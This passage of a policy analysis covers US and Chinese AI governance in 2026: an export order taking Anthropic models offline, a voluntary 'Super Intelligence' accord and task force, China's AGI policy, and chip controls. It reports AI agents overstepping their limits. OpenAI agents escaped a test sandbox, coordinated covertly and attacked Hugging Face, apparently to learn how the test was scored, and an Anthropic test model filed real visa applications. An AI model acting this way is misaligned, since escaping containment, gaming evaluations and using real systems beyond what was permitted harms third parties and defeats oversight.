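Fear of cyberattacks almost certainly triggered the order. The government let the release go ahead, acted within a day of Amazon's warning, and relented after Anthropic had blocked the technique. It also restored Mythos 5 first, to organisations that would use it for defence, which fits a concern about who had a hacking tool. Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that, around the same time, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its forthcoming GPT-5.6 to approved partners.

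The cyber risk explains the severity of the order less well. Officials left weaker models on the market that, by Anthropic's tests, could do the same work. An administration official told Axios that no other model passed the bar Mythos had set. That would justify treating the models differently if the jailbreak had given users access to Mythos's special abilities, but the government has published no evidence that it did.

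Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this was CAISI's role. If CAISI did assess Amazon's finding before the order, it had less than 24 hours to do so. Kessler also confirmed that the order had not gone through the review by other departments that licence applications usually receive.

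The government's quarrel with Anthropic probably made matters worse. Hegseth celebrated the order and said it proved that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the order on the company's reaction to the warning, which had damaged the government's trust. Another source told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix or pause access. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute.

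Revenge alone is a weak explanation for the order, because the government gave both models back to Anthropic after 18 days, while the Pentagon's designation was still in force. More likely, months of conflict had made officials quick to see an ordinary technical disagreement as defiance. The government's gentler treatment of OpenAI does not settle the question, because OpenAI agreed to the government's request before its model was widely available.

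Officials showed very little sign of thinking these models would give anyone a decisive strategic advantage. Lutnick did warn of military intelligence services in China and Russia, but the regulation he used required him to identify such a risk. A government that believed Mythos could decide the balance of power would hardly have let Anthropic offer a version of it to the public, or allowed it back worldwide in under three weeks.

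The cyber explanation for the order is therefore the safest. The quarrel probably also had an effect, but a belief in decisive advantage is unlikely to have been a motive. If CAISI produced an analysis before the order, it could change how much weight the first two explanations deserve.

### A power in reserve

Before June, export controls seemed to give the government little influence over a laboratory that did not work for it. Lutnick then showed that one unreviewed letter could take a commercial product off the market, both in the US and abroad. Politicians in allied countries reassessed their reliance on American AI.

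The letter also made the voluntary reviews of new models, which Trump had set up by executive order on 2 June, seem less voluntary. When a member of Congress asked what would happen if a company did not volunteer, Kessler said that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A person familiar with the events told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime".

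Companies can't tell in advance what would break the rules of such a regime. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask what standard he had applied, whether he had tested other models against it, and who would decide when to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*). In July, Kessler said that he expected the government to develop more rules for frontier releases, but that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

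Secret standards may also discourage openness. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that laboratories might now tell the government less about their models. But competitors have learned that reporting a flaw in a rival's best product can get it taken off the market.

By the start of December 2026, no second order against a model had become public. One may still have been issued, because "is informed" letters are confidential. The public noticed when Fable disappeared, but might not notice if a company received a letter before a launch and delayed the launch.

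In November BIS extended its controls on advanced chips to data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The rule applies to the export of the chips, so it does not depend on treating the use of a model as an export. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS formally removed a control on model weights that the Biden administration had introduced in January 2025 and the Trump administration had never enforced. The government therefore has no standing rule for exporting models, but it has not given up its claim that it can restrict a model by letter.

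The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed in Congress in July, would create a more explicit power. The Department of Homeland Security could order a developer to slow or shut down a frontier model after a catastrophic incident, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). This power would probably not have covered Fable 5, because nobody had shown that the model had caused any harm.

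## The White House's "Super Intelligence" policy of autumn 2026

President Trump's next major steps on AI were much milder than the June order. On 29 September 2026 he renamed the technology "Super Intelligence" and signed a voluntary safety accord with six companies. Five days later he announced a task force to advise him on what else the government should do. He spoke of a contest that only one country could win, but none of these steps legally required a company to do anything.

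### An escape from a test, and calls to slow down

In July, OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's "OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report" (August 2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR's "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA reported in *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* that OpenAI and other companies later disclosed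 more escapes, often weeks or months late, and sometimes only after outside researchers had found them.

Some of the industry's leaders then called for restraint. In "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators in the laboratories, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the pace mattered, and Elon Musk posted that Amodei was right, according to the news agency ANI (September 2026). Several employees of AI companies went further and endorsed Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence.

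Trump did not want to slow AI development, arguing that a slowdown could help Chinese firms and that federal law enforcement could deal with people who misused AI (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task*, 2026). But voters were putting pressure on Congress, and the midterm elections were five weeks away when he acted. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community.

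### A new name with the old definition

In Executive Order 14434, Trump told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Agencies may not acknowledge the old terms "in any applicable setting". Laws and existing regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording.

For now, "Super Intelligence" means the same as "AI". Trump's order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, uses the definition of AI already in federal law, which Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarises as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set. This covers spam filters as well as frontier models. Trump was therefore not announcing that anyone had built a superintelligence, although a foreign official who read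 only the order's title might think so.

Trump wrote that current systems far exceed what scientists imagined when they coined the term "artificial intelligence", and that they create limitless opportunities. He mentioned no danger from AI and no rival country. According to the Hindustan Times, he wanted the new name to improve public opinion of a technology that many people blame for higher electricity prices and lost jobs.

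The order's request for a permanent definition may be its more important part. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft one for Congress, along with any changes needed in other laws. The deadline was 28 November, but Kratsios only had to send the draft to Trump, so he could have met it without a public announcement. A definition limited to the most capable systems would give Congress a category for special rules, while a broad one would change little in the law except the name and could still conflict with the terms in state laws and international standards.

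### What the six companies promised

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Amodei and Musk. In the one-page text, which IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes at length, each company committed to four layers of oversight:

1. Technical controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep models from breaking into other systems.
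2. An internal team checks that these controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the findings and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. They wrote that it might make sense to turn the commitments into laws or regulations "over time".

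The promise about hacking clearly responds to incidents like the one at Hugging Face. But nobody can enforce the accord in court, so Trump could call it only "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Each company can therefore choose its own examiner, who reports to the company's board. None of the four layers gives the government power to delay the release of a model that fails testing.

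*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that, on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking other systems. If so, people inside OpenAI saw the danger. An internal team does little good if executives can ignore it, so much depends on the outside auditor and the board committee.

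Amodei called the accord "a start". It includes a looser version of the outside evaluation he had proposed, but no commitment on the pace of development. Trump's adviser David Sacks was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

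The accord could still come to have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers, and a firm that publicly promised independent audits would be open to that charge if it never held any, though much less so if it held weak ones.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on 4 October. He wrote that it would ensure America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and protect the interests of all Americans. The Force has 120 days, until February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role. The Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026).

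Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the Super Intelligence Force. He is a corporate lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, and he has never worked in the technology industry. The vice-chair is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who fought with Amodei over the military's use of Claude. The other leading members are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office and was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom most other reports leave out.

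Clayton told the Wall Street Journal on the eve of the announcement that "the risk of not being first is high". He argued that falling behind would increase the risks, particularly from adversaries, and that being first would help the United States deal with them. This argument is coherent when applied to rival states, but weaker for dangers from AI itself, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a leading American company. The leading country is also the first to encounter new kinds of failure. Its lead makes it safer only if it uses some of that lead to fix them, and none of the accord's signatories promised to do so.

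In October, soon after the Force was formed, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department between May and August. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that form failed to load, it found the real one online and submitted that instead. The department processed none of the applications. The Force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

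At its first meeting, on 15 October, the Force adopted a charter and divided up the work. The assignments appear in CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*:

- Michael leads a committee on how laboratories should warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.
- Kupor leads one on critical infrastructure.
- Ferguson leads one on law enforcement and responsibility.
- Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, lead a working group on carrying out the accord.

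The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, under Sacks, will separately study the risks. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) lists the study's three subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The third is the closest to the fear that people could lose control of an AI system.

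Michael's role may discourage full reporting. Anthropic would have to report its failures through a system designed by a man who was still calling the company a supply-chain risk in November. In June, the government took Anthropic's best models off the market within a day of hearing about a flaw. Companies will report more fully if they expect help rather than punishment, and Anthropic has had little reason to expect help.

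The day after the meeting, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. Clayton sounded tougher on 17 October, saying the public wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat". By then, the Force was considering compulsory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). But Clayton told CNBC that any enforcement would go through the FTC or the Justice Department, so the Force cannot impose penalties itself. When it met on 12 November, Michael described progress on national reporting standards, and members discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and others to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. No binding rule from the Force was public by early December.

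Meanwhile, other departments adapted to the policy. The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November to coordinate cases against foreign governments, criminal organisations and others who misuse AI, according to the law firm Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* quotes the office's head, Cameron Stanley, as saying its mission is to "ensure decisive military superiority across every domain". The Pentagon said the office's existing programmes would continue unchanged, although the stated mission sounds like the dominance argument.

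Congress did little to turn the policy into law. House Speaker Mike Johnson attended the September meeting and spoke in favour of the accord, and Trump asked Congress to put the new name into statute. By early December there was no sign that Congress had done so or had made the companies' promises compulsory. Congress also faced a deadline that month, when the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was due to expire. The act, which protects companies that monitor for digital threats and share information about them, mattered to the Force's plans.

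This was a much smaller response than the national project Aschenbrenner had predicted. He thought several shocks might set off such a project, including an AI attack and spying on a laboratory, and in 2026 officials faced milder versions of both. The AI attack was the one on Hugging Face. In the spying case, prosecutors charged an OpenAI employee with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, Clayton cited the OpenAI case as evidence of how far people will go to overtake the United States, but did not say that a foreign state was behind it. A more serious attack could still lead to a national project.

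### The June order and the autumn policy as securitisation

The American government's two main responses to AI in 2026 each fit a different part of Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's theory of securitisation.

| Criterion | June order | Autumn policy |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed threat to survival | A threat to national security, described mostly in private | Losing to China, but little talk of survival |
| Audience acceptance | The government did not seek it beforehand | Six companies signed, while most voters wanted stricter rules |
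| Exceptional measures | Two commercial models offline within five hours | None |

In June, Lutnick acted by confidential letter, and officials publicly defended the measure only after Fable had disappeared. Many security experts rejected their arguments, but the measure was still exceptional in the ordinary sense of the word.

The theory can explain how he managed this without first persuading anyone. Buzan and his colleagues accept that when a society has long treated a threat as a security matter, officials no longer have to argue the case each time. Congress had accepted the danger of exporting sensitive technology long before it passed the 2018 law that Lutnick used. But it is hard to treat that law as consent to switch off a product that millions of people used to write letters and software.

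The public language was much stronger in autumn. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins", Trump said at the signing, adding that there would probably be no second place. Putin had told Russian schoolchildren much the same in 2017. Buzan and his colleagues use the term "securitising move" for an attempt to present something as a threat to survival, which succeeds only if the audience accepts it. Even that term overstates Trump's remarks, because he spoke of winning and losing and never claimed that the country might not survive.

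The companies made the more alarming claim. Basu reports that Anthropic warned in a leaked investor prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Voters were already willing to accept stronger measures than Trump offered, and much of the public wanted them, whereas the theory usually describes a government that uses fear to win over a reluctant public. Many voters, however, were worried about electricity bills and jobs, which are matters for ordinary politics.

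The two episodes show that an official's language is a poor guide to what a government will do. They cannot refute the theory, which does not claim that every dramatic speech leads to exceptional measures. The powers a government already holds are a better guide, because Lutnick could act by letter while a compulsory audit would probably need a new law. But they are still an incomplete guide, since Lutnick could have tried another letter against OpenAI in the autumn and there is no public sign that he did.

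Even compulsory incident reports would be normal regulation rather than securitisation, since airlines have filed them for decades. Normal regulation is what the administration has tried hardest to avoid.

### Security as an argument against regulation

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri objects that governments use the language of national security to block regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he argues that they give up safety rules in the hope of winning a race. He counters that AI capabilities spread too quickly for any lead to last and that unsafe systems make every country less secure. He thinks the belief that deregulation will win the race survives because it suits technology companies and politicians.

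Official documents contain plenty of the reasoning Abiri describes. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump linked American leadership in AI to national security and "dominance across many domains", and said he had told his administration to remove barriers to that leadership. The Justice Department's new group also absorbed an earlier task force that had been set up to challenge state AI laws in court. The administration was therefore willing to use compulsion, but against states that wanted to regulate AI companies.

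The government replies that regulation would cause the United States to lose its lead. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House order from June, Trump credited that lead to the industry's talent and to his refusal to impose "overly burdensome regulation". Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September that governments should avoid new international structures that could hold back innovation. If China would use a lead to threaten the United States, a rule that slows American companies does have a security downside.

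The size of that burden depends on the rule. A long government review of every new model could delay American companies by months, whereas an incident report takes a few people a few days and might help other companies avoid the same failure. The government's reply is also harder to accept because its own June order took two of the best American models off the market. A clear law might have harmed the industry less than that order did.

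Abiri's claim about motives is harder to test. Trump already opposed tighter regulation before the attack on Hugging Face, and he has always defended that position on both economic and security grounds. He may sincerely believe both arguments. The Force's report in February 2027 will offer better evidence, since officials who cared only about avoiding regulation would have little reason to recommend compulsory reporting.

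## China's response to AGI and its talks with the United States

American officials often justify light regulation by pointing to a race with China. Chinese leaders want to lead in AI, and their official documents have mentioned AGI since 2023, but only briefly and mostly in economic plans. In autumn 2026 Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed on regular talks about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. According to an American official, they also agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions, but neither government has published a text of that promise.

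### What Chinese leaders have published on AGI

The Politburo, a body of 24 senior officials, first promoted "general artificial intelligence" in late April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. China's 2017 AI plan and later documents had rarely mentioned general systems, according to GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*. The Politburo gave the subject one sentence, asking for attention to its development, a good environment for innovation, and precautions against risk. The sentence came from a meeting on the economy and, as translated in ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy Renaissance*, follows a passage on electric cars and charging stations.

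The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean AGI or "general-purpose AI". Jiang and Feng of the South China Morning Post translated it as AGI. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* prefers "general-purpose", which implies a system that can do many kinds of work but not one that surpasses people. The timing supports this milder reading, since ChatGPT, a general-purpose system, had just become famous.

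In April 2025 Xi chaired the Politburo's first study session on AI since 2018. He called for self-reliance and told officials to be "strongly oriented toward applications", according to CSET's translation, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). He also asked for new AI laws and better monitoring of risks. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology, explains in DigiChina's *Forum* that Xi uses such sessions to show industry the direction he favours.

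The State Council turned that preference into targets in its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which called for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A government can meet such targets with useful, cheap AI, even if another country has the most capable model.

In March 2026, China's legislature approved a new five-year plan of about 140 pages, which includes one clause promising to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. It suggests that Beijing chose the word "explore" because it is not yet convinced that larger versions of today's models are the only route to more general AI, or because it is reluctant to tie national strategy to a disputed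 idea. The newsletter *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* found that much of the plan's wording on AI came almost unchanged from AI Plus.

Another commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that even a short clause in a five-year plan can matter, because officials' promotions often depend on the plan's priorities. But this clause sets no date, budget or test of success for AGI, so officials seeking promotion have little specific to work toward.

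### Wide use or a race for AGI

Most specialists who read these documents think the Chinese government wants the whole economy to use AI. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds that Beijing treats AI as a general-purpose technology and prioritizes practical uses over frontier research alone. Kyle Chan told Congress much the same.

Others see a broader Chinese effort to reach AGI. In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025), William Hannas and colleagues at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that American companies had bet heavily on language models, while the Chinese state also supported other routes to general AI, including systems modelled on the brain. They argued that this might leave China better placed if language models stall. On this view, Chinese scientists' doubts about language models do not show a lack of interest in AGI.

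China also has advocates of a crash programme. In 2023 Zhu Songchun, who heads a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, proposed that China give AGI the priority it had once given to "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that produced its nuclear weapons, missiles and first satellite. His proposal closely resembles the American proposals for a Manhattan Project, and the Chinese government has not publicly adopted it either.

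Chinese companies are more open about their ambitions. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has made AGI his company's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence the ultimate aim. Companies can therefore race to build such systems without a state project, as they did in the United States.

China's policy on chips is better evidence of what its leaders believe than a clause in a plan. They have pressed the country's laboratories to use domestic hardware, according to *China Bulletin April 2 2026* (2026) from the USCC, the American commission that had called for a race to AGI. A government that expected AGI within a few years, and expected the winner to dominate, would want its laboratories to have the best chips available. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it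 could buy with a licence. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that China was probably "many years behind" in building its own.

Bessent had reason to play down China's progress. Beijing also has another reason to avoid American chips, which is that Washington can cut off the supply. A country preparing for a long race might accept slower chips now in return for independence later. The policy is therefore evidence that Beijing does not think AGI is close, though it may still want to build it eventually.

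Public evidence suggests that the Chinese state is prioritizing wide use of AI while staying involved in AGI research. No published evidence shows a national project to win a decisive strategic advantage. A secret project is possible, but it would compete with Chinese companies for chips, electricity and researchers.

### What the Chinese military expects from AI

The People's Liberation Army expects AI to change war whether or not anyone builds AGI. It calls the new form of war "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI helps find targets, advise commanders and control weapons. Chinese strategists treat it as the stage after "informatised" warfare, which depends on networks and precision weapons. In a 2019 defence white paper, the government wrote that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon". According to the defence publisher Janes, the 2026 five-year plan made the transition a military priority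 and emphasised autonomous systems and networked information.

The Pentagon's annual reports on the PLA describe a more specific concept than these official positions do. In "multi-domain precision warfare", AI would search large amounts of data for weak points in an enemy's forces so that Chinese units could strike them quickly. Making decisions faster than the enemy could give China a large advantage in a single campaign, but much less than permanent dominance over every rival.

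Individual officers have gone further. Chen Hanghui, of an army command college in Nanjing, wrote in 2016 of a coming "singularity" on the battlefield, when combat would become too fast for people to follow. The American analyst Elsa Kania made the idea well known abroad in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017). She also quoted Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then head of the Central Military Commission's science and technology body, who thought AI would bring a profound military revolution. Liu was senior enough to influence research, but neither his prediction nor Chen's was doctrine.

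If Chen is right that people are too slow to follow the fighting, commanders must either slow their machines down or let them act alone. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, sees a less visible danger as well. He says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that officers under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. They would still approve each attack but would have no time to judge it.

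Many Chinese defence experts also worry about the reliability of military AI. Sam Bresnick of CSET studied 59 Chinese journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found concerns about poor data, weak networks, inadequate testing and accidental escalation. JASON's scientists had raised similar doubts about American systems. The articles reflect discussion among Chinese specialists, so they don't establish what the high command has decided.

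The Communist Party has a further reason for caution. It controls the army partly through political commissars, who share authority with commanders and monitor their loyalty. Nobody can question a neural network about its loyalty, and it is hard to predict how it would behave in an unfamiliar crisis. But a leader who distrusted his generals might prefer a machine that carried out his orders without them. Xi has removed many senior officers, including a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission in 2025, so he may be both wary of such a machine and drawn to it.

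The PLA's public doctrine does not clearly address AGI. The closest official reference to the dominance argument is in a 2021 paper for the United Nations, in which Chinese diplomats urged major powers to keep weapons under human control and not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI. The request would suit a country that expected to be behind, but it also shows that Chinese officials took the possibility of such an advantage seriously enough to argue against seeking it.

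### From Lima to Washington

On 16 November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden met in Lima and reached their first agreement on military AI, affirming that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this statement in their published accounts of the meeting. The National Security Commission on AI had recommended seeking this commitment in 2021, and others had also called for it.

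Neither leader gave up much by making the promise, because no president wants a machine to start a nuclear war without permission. The promise does not cover AI that detects incoming missiles or advises the person who decides whether to launch. Neither country can inspect the other's command system to check whether the other is keeping the promise.

Talks on AI resumed slowly under Trump. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start discussions between their governments. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first such dialogue of Trump's administration. The two presidents also adopted a Chinese phrase, a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". American arms negotiators usually take "strategic stability" to mean that neither side gains by using nuclear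 weapons first. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) notes that China uses the phrase as much for politics and economics as for military matters.

Some Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it was losing. China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, and Asia Times (2026) reported claims in state media that the Americans feared Beijing was gaining the advantage. Trump, meanwhile, was telling Americans that the United States was well ahead. If each government thinks the other is negotiating from weakness, they may still talk, but neither will offer much.

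During Xi's visit to Washington in late September, the two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a direct channel for AI incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), both governments confirmed the channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House also said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but in November the Chinese state news agency Xinhua still used "artificial intelligence" in English.

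The White House did not say what would count as an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that American negotiators had earlier proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. That standard could cover an escaped model attacking a foreign power grid, but each government would decide for itself whether a smaller failure qualified. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

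### The Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific economies.

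Bessent announced the military agreement on American television on 20 November. He described it in three ways that do not mean the same thing:

- people should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes;
- AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions";
- no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved".

If a general orders an attack and a thousand drones then choose their own targets, the order satisfies the third version, but the drones' choices would violate the first. Whether they violate the second depends on whether "autonomous" refers to the whole attack or to each drone.

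The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that the two countries should communicate more about AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's own view rather than a joint commitment, and it doesn't mention military operations. Xi's words are broader than Bessent's in one respect, because they would also apply to a civilian system that escaped its developer's control.

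Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, since China has long supported human control in principle. But VOA, an American state broadcaster, confirmed that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. In late November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

| Agreement | Subject | Published text | Means of checking |
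|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Matching sentences in both governments' accounts | None |
| Washington, September 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel | Official statements, with no definition of an incident | None announced |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military action | None; the source is Bessent | None announced |

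The strictest version of the promise, to put a person in every military decision, would go beyond existing American rules. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but this does not mean that a person must approve every target. Hegseth had also announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and he would have had to rethink his plans for it if Trump had really made such a promise. Chinese diplomats also left room for autonomous weapons in a 2018 paper for UN talks. They defined unacceptable ones as machines that nobody can stop once they start, a definition that few real weapons would meet.

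Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). He also repeated that whoever wins the technology wins. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already warned that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The administration was therefore willing to discuss safety with China but gave no sign that it would accept a binding limit on American AI.

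Trump and Xi were expected to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in December. By the start of that month, neither government had published rules for the incident channel or a text of the Shenzhen promise.

### New chip controls in the same week

On 16 November, the Commerce Department filed new restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that they took effect on 19 November, the day the presidents met in Shenzhen.

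Chinese companies had got round the earlier controls by renting time in other countries on the most advanced American chips, which they could not buy. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips as local companies built data centres to serve customers in China.

Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Exporters must find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. The rule can also apply to chips already abroad if their owner starts renting them to a Chinese company. Most shipments to Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries now also need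 a licence, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800, and the threshold equals about 750 H100s. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 chips of a similar type to train the model behind its breakthrough in early 2025, so a Chinese company would need a licensed supplier to rent even half that number. Running a shop's recommendation system is exempt, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

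The rule may not survive a court challenge. Commerce's earlier guidance on remote access weakens its case here, as it did against Fable 5. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also points out that Commerce had supported a bill to give it the authority it now appears to claim. But Commerce's case is stronger than it was against Fable 5, because the chips themselves were exported.

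Commerce announced that its own rule had been written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement inside the government. It also means that Bessent's department, the Treasury, was behind both the chip restrictions and the talks. Bessent saw no contradiction, because he thought Chinese models were dangerous and American laboratories therefore had to stay ahead. He told CNBC that any AI-based attack came from Chinese models. This was wrong, since OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face in July.

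Fear of AGI is only one possible reason for the restrictions. The loophole was well known, and Congress was pressing for tighter enforcement. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang had also just resigned amid allegations about his relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. China called the accusations groundless, and Nvidia had earlier said its board had no reason to believe company secrets were compromised. The scandal probably affected the timing more than any forecast did.

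China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the rule. Bloomberg reported in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that the commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures. China could restrict exports of gallium, germanium and other minerals that American industry needs, and its suspension of an earlier ban on exporting them to the United States was due to end that month. Xi nevertheless gave Trump an unusually warm welcome, probably because he saw the president as the best protection against harsher controls.

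### What rivals can agree on

China and the United States can agree most easily on promises that neither would gain much by breaking. If a government gains *g* by cheating, expects to be caught with probability *q*, and would then suffer a penalty *P*, it has reason to comply when *g* is less than *q* × *P*. Without inspections, *q* is close to zero, so a government has reason to comply only if *g* is also close to zero.

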